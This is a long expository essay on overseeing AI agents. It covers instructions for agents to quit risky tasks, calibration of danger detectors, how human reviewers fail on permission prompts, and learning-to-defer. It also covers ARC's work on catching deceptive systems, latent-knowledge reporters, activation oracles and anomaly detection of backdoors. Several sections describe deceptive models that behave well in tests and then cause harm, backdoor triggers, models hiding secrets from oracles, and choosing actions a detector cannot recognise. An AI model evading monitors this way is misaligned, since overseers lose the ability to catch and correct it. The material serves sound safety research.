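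Language-model agents can also be given instructions about when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) found that these had a large effect in an experiment using ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. In these tasks, the user means no harm but leaves out something important. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to give delivery access to Alice Smith, and the agent could give it to the wrong person.

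Twelve models attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions did not mention quitting, and the second set added permission to quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information, or knew too little to judge the risk. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

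Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These effects varied widely between models.

| Model | Safety without and with the detailed instructions | Helpfulness without and with them | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
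| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks but was almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway, which is plausible given how low the helpfulness scores already were. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 across the six proprietary models, but small gains among the open-weight models brought the average change across all models close to zero.

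Plaut, one of the experiment's researchers, acknowledges that the results don't establish whether the option to quit made agents safer or whether any instruction to be careful would have done the same. The team plans to add a control prompt that stresses safety without mentioning quitting.

I think the choice of tasks is an equally serious limitation. All 144 ToolEmu tasks have a risk built in, so an agent that quit every task would be very safe, and there are no harmless tasks on which quitting would clearly be a false alarm. The helpfulness score partly makes up for this, but the results are still weaker evidence that agents can tell which tasks to quit than that instructions can make them quit more often.

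Agents may need such firm instructions partly because of how developers measure them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common benchmarks reward agents for going ahead. In one, a database task counts as solved if the final table is correct, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that checked it. They also cite a finding that graders for web agents give no points for abstaining, the same score as for leaking someone's credit card details.

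### Confident errors

Few studies measure calibration in models built as safety classifiers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) does so for guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. A detector that judges actions needs accurate scores at much lower probabilities, and checking them takes many examples. To confirm at the usual 95% level that fewer than 1 in 10,000 allowed actions are harmful, people would have to examine about 30,000 of them and find no harmful ones.

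A deployed detector's ratings may also give little sign that it is missing a rule. Codex's detector rated most out-of-scope actions as authorised when it lacked the rule that limited the task.

There is even less evidence about harms that were absent from a classifier's training. One of the probes that Wang and colleagues tested missed most malicious requests in an unfamiliar dataset, but that result is about the probe's accuracy, not its confidence. The closest parallel may be the CoinRun agent, whose internal state did not represent the coin, so no score computed from that state could reflect that the coin was in the wrong place. A detector trained on accidents in which ownership never mattered might similarly fail to represent who owns a file. Its confidence would then be the same for Alex's files as for a colleague's, even if the owners' names were in its input.

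A referral threshold does not help with such errors. A calibrated detector would put the chance of harm in Alex's case at 20%, well above the 1% cutoff calculated earlier, and refer the command. Suppose instead that the detector has seen thousands of harmless cleanups and no harmful ones, and puts the chance at 0.1%. It would then allow the command without referring it to the person who could have recognised the tenth file.

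Lowering the threshold to 0.05% would send Alex's command to a reviewer, along with every other action that scores above it. If 95% of harmless actions score higher than the command, people have to review about 95% of all actions before they reach it. Reviewing 100 of every 10,000 actions covers only the top 1%, and reviewing ten times as many covers only the top 10%. In practice, no threshold that keeps the number of reviews manageable would send reviewers a harmful action to which the detector gives a very low score.

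A detector's confident errors are easier to find when it blocks a harmless action, because the user usually notices that the work has stopped. If it allows a harmful action, the error can go unnoticed for months. If a company checks its detector only against cases that reviewers have examined, the detector may look well calibrated because those cases leave out its confident misses.

Reviewers can find some of these misses by also examining a random sample of the allowed actions, because random selection doesn't depend on the detector's confidence. This is slow when harm is rare. If 8 of 100,000 allowed actions are harmful, reviewing a random 1% of them (1,000 actions) has about an 8% chance of catching at least one harmful action.

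Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should pause whenever it is missing specific information that the next operation requires, regardless of the model's confidence. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus" and the payroll tool requires an employee number, an amount and a reason, the agent has to ask, even if the model is sure which Sarah the user means. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios usable.

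For Alex's agent, the requirement could be that every file has a confirmed owner before the agent deletes anything in a shared directory. If a file had no confirmed owner, the agent would have to stop, even if the detector estimated the chance of harm at 0.1%. But someone has to write that requirement beforehand, so it protects only against harms people have already thought of.

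## What human reviewers add and how they fail

Referring an action to a person helps only if that person has relevant knowledge that the detector lacks, and the time and attention to use it. Even a careful member of a security team who receives only Alex's request and the ten file names has the same information as the detector, and can't separate cases that look identical any better. The colleague would recognise the tenth file, but Alex might not.

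The earlier calculations with Chow's rule assumed a reviewer who is always right, and the mentor theorems took the mentor's choices as the standard. Recent experiments have measured how far real reviewers fall short of these assumptions.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's detector blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the detector's rate stayed flat.

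The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the detector missed, so a system that stopped every command that either the detector blocked or a tester refused would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. A reviewer is most valuable where the detector is wrong, but the testers did worse there, refusing 5% of the commands it missed compared with 15% of those it blocked.

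These figures probably understate how well people can review actions that affect their own work. The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, so they could not lose their own database or recognise a colleague's file. The study therefore measured their attention but left out most of the knowledge that makes human review useful.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It reported no false-alarm rate for this test, but auto mode has a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, so the detector probably wasn't blocking most commands.

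Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manual approval sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

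Many users also stop reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

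### Asking about commands, plans and consequences

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The gap suggests that people engage more when deciding what they want, which they know better than anyone, than when judging what a command does. It doesn't prove that people are better at spotting danger in plans, because most commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

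Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) fit this reading. The participants cared whether an action matched their wishes, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Users can't learn any of this from a bare command. They also see a plan before any step has run. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end of the task as the dominant practice in agent systems, but confirmation at that point would be too late for Alex's colleague.

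*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of a prompt affects decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's data came from.

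Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer received | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The same, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
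| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

The sum of the two error rates falls from 0.63 in the first row to 0.38 in the last, so the reviewers weren't just becoming stricter. Most of the improvement came from giving them the rule and the relevant facts, as it did for the detectors that Yang and colleagues tested.

The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating it lowered approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests both with and without the stated consequence.

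Human reviewers can approve many harmful actions even when a detector refers every one to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven. A group that had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of them, so removing eight harmless prompts didn't improve decisions.

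A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

These participants were much more selective than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The prompts were in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope.

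Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. A user who approves such a call supplies the missing authorisation rule.

### When an AI says that it has abstained

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that when a model abstains, people decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it alone or together, so every case required three treatment decisions.

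Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed every score. For the other 134, it withheld 28 of its 135 predictions and showed "the model defers to you" instead. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not indicate whether the AI had predicted the condition. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's predictions were unreliable.

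| | No AI | AI's score displayed | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

In the first column, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time on predictions that the AI nearly always got wrong, which shows what a reviewer can add. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they had the patient's history, test results and X-ray, and spent about two minutes on each case.

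Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the baseline, but missed treatments stayed as common as under wrong advice. Their rise from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the remaining shortfall in overall accuracy was not. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, which psychologists call availability bias. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also differed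 in age, sex and profession.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and a real system would choose less well. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference.

A danger detector that checks for several kinds of harm could cause the same problem. Suppose it reports that Alex's command leaks no data and doesn't touch the live system, but gives no verdict on ownership. A reviewer might take the two clear results as a sign that ownership is fine too. The clinicians' additional errors were failures to act, and a reviewer's equivalent error would be letting the command run. Telling the reviewer that the owner of the tenth file is unknown might work better than referring the command without explanation, though the experiment didn't include such a message.

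### Learning to defer

Since reviewers also make mistakes, a detector's uncertainty isn't a sufficient reason to refer a case. Methods for learning to defer use past cases to estimate who is likelier to be right about a new one. Suppose every error has a loss of 1. If the detector would be wrong about case x with probability d(x), the person would be wrong with probability h(x), and asking has a loss of c, the detector should refer the case when

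h(x) + c < d(x)

Chow's rule is the special case in which h(x) is always zero. With several possible reviewers, the case goes to whoever has the lowest expected loss, including the fee for asking.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends this to choosing what information the expert receives, because the same information can be decisive for one expert and useless to another. Alex's command is an example. Given the earlier figures for such requests, a security reviewer who doesn't know what Alex meant would be wrong at least 20% of the time, with or without the owners' names. Alex, who knows the rule, would also be wrong 20% of the time without the names, but never with them. Referring the command reduces errors only if it goes to Alex and the prompt includes the owners' names.

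When reviewers' time is limited, the rule changes, because each referral uses time that might be more useful on another case. If every case takes equally long to review, the detector should refer those where the reviewer's judgement is expected to prevent the largest loss, until the review time runs out. These aren't necessarily the cases the detector is least certain about, since the reviewer may be just as uncertain about them.

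*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) also counts the loss from waiting. In its model, the system refers a case if the expected loss from the AI's own answer exceeds the loss from one more referral, which includes the delay to everything behind it. Suppose each waiting case adds a loss of 1 per round, the experts have an even chance of finishing one case in each round, and no more cases arrive. Adding a case to an empty queue then adds an expected waiting loss of 2, while adding it to a queue of ten adds 22. If the AI's own answer has an expected loss of 10, the case is worth referring when the queue is empty but not when it already holds ten cases.

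Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates experts who improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse with each case. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. A method that tracked how many cases the expert had handled beat methods that ignored this on all four image datasets. Because the fatigue was simulated, the result shows that tracking workload helps if people tire in roughly this way. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that they do, and that they can tire within a single session.

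### When more referrals catch fewer harms

The earlier example had 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. We now assume that the reviewers have 500 minutes in total. The recognition rates below are invented.

| | 100 referrals | 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 18 |
| Time per case | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful action | 90% | 30% |
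| Harmful actions stopped | 9 | 5.4 |

With ten times as many referrals, the detector sends reviewers eight more harmful actions, but the reviewers stop about four fewer than before. The detector's miss rate falls from 50% to 10%, so a company that measured only the detector would think the change had improved safety.

The larger number of referrals would be an improvement if reviewers still recognised more than half of the harmful actions in 30 seconds. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 76% of harmful actions in about that time when the prompt stated the consequence, but half of their cases were harmful. Here fewer than 2% of cases are harmful, which is closer to what Anthropic's testers faced. Those testers stopped about 5% of harmful actions after 50 prompts. At that rate, the reviewers here would stop about one harmful action out of 18.

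Reviewers with too many referrals could spend five minutes on each of the 100 with the highest danger scores and leave the rest to a default. They would again stop nine harmful actions, plus any others that the default blocks. Anthropic similarly recommends auto mode for most work but tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

More time per case isn't always better. Going by the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, a reviewer would stop about 50 harmful requests an hour with short descriptions and about 41 with consequence statements, because reviewers get through twice as many short descriptions. If the queue never empties and unreviewed actions go ahead, the quicker, less accurate review prevents more harm. If reviewers can finish the queue either way, consequence statements prevent more.

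### Scoring the reviewers as part of the system

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose evaluating an AI agent together with the people who check its work. If the agent handles a share k of cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers correctly resolve a share r of the rest, then

reliability = k × a + (1 − k) × r

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems that answered audit questions about 750 hospital cases. Each system gave its confidence in its answers, and cases with confidence below a threshold went to review. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But meeting a reliability target of 76% required sending 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to review and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's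 confidence better predicted its errors.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, without having people review these cases. No system was more than 90% accurate on the cases it kept, so none could exceed 90% overall. The researchers also calculated the lowest review success rate at which each system would still meet the target. It was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which would miss the target if reviewers did slightly worse than assumed.

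Assuming a single success rate for reviewers is also optimistic, because an AI tends to refer the hard cases, and reviewers can give each case less attention as the queue grows. For a danger detector, overall reliability has the same weakness as selective risk when harm is rare, but the framework permits a separate limit on severe failures. A developer could also multiply the share of harmful actions that the detector refers by the share of those that reviewers stop. In Yan's group with the model that referred actions, the model referred 100% of the harmful actions and reviewers stopped 54% of them.

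The same calculation for Anthropic's study gives a much worse result. If auto mode had referred the 937 commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had made the same decisions, they would have stopped 137, and the share of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 89% to 13%. Testers might have looked more carefully at a prompt if they had known a detector had flagged it. A company can check this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among its own referrals and counting how many its reviewers refuse.

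## How a detector can obtain the knowledge it lacks

A detector's lowest possible error rates depend on what it can observe and how much it can compute, and developers can change both. Getting the missing knowledge to the detector is hard, especially when only the acting system has it.

### Four advantages for a weaker detector

ARC suggests four ways to help a weaker, trusted model judge the actions of a stronger one. The weaker model could have more time, question the stronger one, run experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

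More time helps when the detector has the information it needs but hasn't finished working through it. For example, it can go through a long script line by line and work out what each part does. But studying Alex's ten file names for longer won't reveal who owns the files.

A detector can learn facts about the situation by questioning the acting system. Alex's agent searched the directory, so it may have received the owners' names along with the file names. ARC would have the weaker model ask what each part of an action is for and check the answers for inconsistencies. This works less well if the acting system is persuasive, so the detector should preferably ask where to find the evidence. If the agent answers that the directory listing includes the owners' names, the detector can read the listing itself.

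Experiments can reveal facts that nobody has written down. One deployment tool replaced a user's source code with a comment, and a trial run on a copy of the project would have exposed the problem beforehand. But a trial run on a copy of Alex's directory would show only that ten files disappear as intended, not whether a colleague still needs one of them.

Flagging whatever the detector doesn't understand adds no knowledge. In effect it lowers the threshold, which brings back the many false alarms. If 5% of harmless actions contain something the weaker model can't follow, it will flag about 5,000 of every 100,000. That share will probably grow as acting systems become more capable and their ordinary work gets harder to follow. The policy wouldn't have saved the colleague's file either, because a command that deletes ten named files is easy to understand, and the detector would have to realise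 that ownership matters before it could notice that it didn't know who owned them.

### A low chance of detection and no chance

ARC mainly wants to find out whether an acting system is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can cause harm later. Even a poor detector can help if it has some chance of recognising the harm.

Suppose a deceptive system attempts something catastrophic in 1 of every 10,000 tests, because it mistakes the test for a real situation. The detector recognises only 1% of these attempts. Over three million tests, the system makes about 300 attempts and the detector flags about three of them, with a 95% chance of flagging at least one. If a benign system makes no such attempts and the detector raises no false alarms, a single flag is enough to tell the two systems apart.

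If the deceptive system chooses only actions that the detector cannot recognise, all 300 attempts pass and the two systems look the same after any number of tests.

False alarms can also hide the difference. If the detector flags 0.1% of harmless actions, three million tests produce about 3,000 false alarms, and that number varies by about 55 between runs by chance, so three extra flags would be too few to notice. A detector that flags everything it doesn't understand therefore overloads its reviewers and also weakens the statistical test meant to make up for its poor recognition.

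A deceptive system might slip up far less often than this. ARC describes a skilled robber who gets caught one time in a trillion, too rarely for any practical number of tests to reveal. ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the structure of the network. In its example, a detector flags an action only if 20 internal quantities are all too large. If each is too large 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a flag is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. When ARC published this in 2024, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an established technique that draws rare inputs more often and corrects for doing so.

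A detector that judges live actions is close to useless if it recognizes only 1% of harmful ones, since the other 99% go ahead. But the difference between a low chance of recognizing harm and no chance matters when developers can test a system at length before anyone relies on it.

### When checking is easier than doing

A weaker model can supervise a stronger one only if judging an action takes less ability than devising it. For some problems this is plainly true. ARC gives the following formula, in which each x is either true or false:

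(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Setting x₁, x₃ and x₅ to true makes all three brackets true, which a reader can confirm in seconds. For formulas with very many variables, researchers widely believe that finding a solution can take an impractical amount of computation. Checking a proposed solution still takes only one pass through the brackets. Similarly, someone who could never have found a mathematical proof can often check it line by line.

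This advantage is greater for proving that something exists than for proving that it doesn't. A solution to a formula proves that the formula has one, but no known method always gives a short proof when there is none. A danger detector often needs to prove that something doesn't exist, such as an input that would make a script wipe the database. Finding one such input would prove the script harmful, but testing a thousand others without harm wouldn't prove it safe. A developer could require the acting system to supply a proof of safety with each script. The detector could check these proofs with little computation, but it would have to reject every harmless script for which the acting system couldn't find a proof.

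The long-run effects of a plan are even harder to judge. Suppose an AI system proposes a 20-year plan for a city's water supply. To judge whether the reservoirs will run dry, the detector has to forecast rainfall, population growth and how farmers will respond to new prices, which is most of the work that went into the plan. If the acting system is the better forecaster, the detector can't check its forecasts with a quick calculation, and it can't wait 20 years to see whether the reservoirs run dry.

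Checking an answer also requires a standard to judge it by. The formula includes everything needed for that, but Alex's request leaves out whose files the agent may delete, and skill at checking can't supply that information.

### Harm that the acting system foresees

When an acting system plans harm, it contains the knowledge that the detector lacks. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a system is very unlikely to take one by accident. A system that causes a catastrophe on purpose must have predicted the outcome in some form and used that prediction to select its action. A detector that could read the prediction wouldn't need to be able to make it independently.

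*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this idea into a research problem. Latent knowledge here means knowledge that a model uses in its computation but doesn't report. In the paper's example, an AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to understand, so people judge the predicted footage instead. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve.

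Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and a person who watches only the predicted footage can't tell the difference. But to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering.

Extra cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think they are worth having. But they don't want to depend on extra cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to be in the position of continually adding sensors to guard against one's own security system.

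They would prefer to ask the predictor. Developers would add a part called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then rely on it in harder ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
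- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree in every case that people can judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it on camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

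The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one proposal for separating honest reporters from human simulators. The proposal uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to answer the same in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers that differ aren't necessarily true, so this reward alone wouldn't guarantee an honest reporter.

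### Reading internal states in practice

Experiments show that a model's activations can contain answers that its output doesn't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions was logically valid. Half were, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures that weren't in the probe's training data.

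Most of this knowledge was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89, but the scores were so skewed toward "yes" that the model always gave that answer. Correcting the skew with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A developer who suspects that a detector has information its answers don't reflect should therefore try its output scores before building anything more elaborate.

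Villuri and colleagues also gave models a series of moves made by an ant on a grid and asked them to judge whether a statement about where the ant ended up was true. On paths too long for the model to track, the probe scored 0.58, not far above chance. The model had mostly failed to work out the answer, so its activations contained little information about it.

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect from labelled examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model that takes another model's activations and any question about them as input, and answers in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the examined model to report on that model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several levels of oversight, without reading its internal states, in the hope of drawing out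 its knowledge of how an ideal evaluator would judge.

A trained reader can also have blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, and then compared three kinds of activation oracle.

| What the oracle was trained on | Secret words recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
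| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle trained on a model did worst at finding that model's secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the oracle contained the information but did not report it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. If the same happens with harmful goals, a company that trains an oracle on the same system that the oracle supervises could miss whatever is always present in that system.

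*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to train a reader without knowing the right answers. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. An auditor with text descriptions of the model's activations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools. The higher rate helps an investigator who can try repeatedly, but it is far too low for a detector that gets one chance at each action. The descriptions sometimes include invented details. Each one also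 takes hundreds of tokens, so Anthropic considers it impractical to produce them for every token of a long transcript.

### Normal and abnormal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids the need for an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the same diamond:

1. Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
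2. They find an explanation, based on the predictor's internal workings, of why it predicts a picture of a diamond. Roughly, the diamond's atoms stay where they are and reflect light into the camera.
3. When a new plan leads to the same picture, they test whether that explanation still accounts for it.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the old explanation for it no longer applies. A detector could flag the plan because of that change, without a concept of theft. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input looks familiar.

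The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an explanation when it made the proposal, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Other researchers have since tested simpler substitutes.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained others. Their detectors learned what normal processing looked like on easy questions, then had to spot the shortcut on hard ones. Detectors did well on some tasks, particularly arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC on tasks other than arithmetic was below 0.8 for every method, and often close to chance. Performance also fell on most tasks when the researchers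 used a wider variety of names, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising names.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the model's loss on each input changes. Losses on inputs that rely on the same internal mechanism should rise and fall together. If the loss on a new input doesn't move with the losses on a set of trusted inputs, the detector flags the new input.

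In one test, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, and the best of four detectors that read activations scored 0.76. In another test, the researchers had trained the model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The method still had a perfect AUROC of 1.0, while the best of the others scored 0.91.

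These backdoors were planted, so each had one distinct mechanism to find. The method also takes more compute than reading activations, because it runs the model repeatedly. It needs examples in which people trust both the output and how the model reached it. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of trusted examples. At that rate, a detector for coding agents would need to be followed by a second, more precise check.

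A deeper problem is that an action can be new but harmless. Suppose a robber tunnels under the vault for the first time and the system responds by filling the tunnel with concrete. The diamond is safe, but for a reason absent from the trusted cases. A strict detector would flag this as an anomaly, and a lenient one might accept some forms of tampering. The Alignment Research Center adds that even a correct flag may not be enough when the stakes are high, because shutting the system down could itself cause a catastrophe, or people may be unable to judge the flagged case.

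### Accidents that nobody foresaw

All these methods look for something in the acting system that separates harmful actions from harmless ones. If Alex's agent never read the owners' names, its internal states contain no information about who owns the tenth file, so no probe or oracle can extract it. Mechanistic anomaly detection has no anomaly to flag either, because the agent deletes the tenth file by the same process and for the same reason as the other nine.

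ARC deliberately sets such accidents aside. To tell a deceptive system from a benign one, ARC needs to notice when a system might choose to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't need to know how often a benign system would cause one by mistake. Its claim that systems don't cause catastrophes by accident is plausible for building a doomsday device, but much weaker for a coding agent, which can destroy a company's only copy of its records with one wrong path in a deletion command.

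Some accidents fall in between, because the acting system has the evidence but doesn't use it. For example, the models in Anthropic's security tests might have represented internally that their targets were real, in which case a probe could have flagged the danger. Or they might never have concluded this, as with the ant's longer paths.

For accidents, giving the detector the missing fact is usually more direct than looking for it inside the acting system. Querying the owners of ten files takes almost no effort. But someone has to think of the danger beforehand to prepare the right query.

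### Choosing a default

A developer has to choose in advance what happens when the detector can't get the knowledge before it must decide. Each of the following policies has drawbacks, but would protect the colleague's file in at least some cases.

**Asking for the rule in advance.** The agent could ask Alex at the start whose files it may delete. This would supply a missing authorisation rule, and stating the rule reduced both kinds of error in the experiments with coding agents. But asking takes Alex's time on every task, even when the answer turns out not to matter. People also find it hard to write rules for situations they haven't met. Most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote were instructions for the agent to ask later.

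**Permitting only listed actions.** A list of permitted actions blocks anything new, so it protects against dangers nobody has thought of. It also blocks harmless new work, and users respond by broadening the list. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad because they would let commands bypass the detector.

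Besides Anthropic's ban on sending code or secrets outside, organisations can ban other whole categories of action, even when a user asks for them. A ban applies whatever the user intends, so the detector doesn't need an authorisation rule for the particular case. But a ban also stops legitimate work in the same category, and a user who leaves auto mode to get around it loses the detector's protection for everything else as well. The detector may also need facts to apply a ban, such as whether an upload is going to a public or a private repository. A ban on deleting anything in a shared directory would need no such check, but Alex would have to delete nine files by hand.

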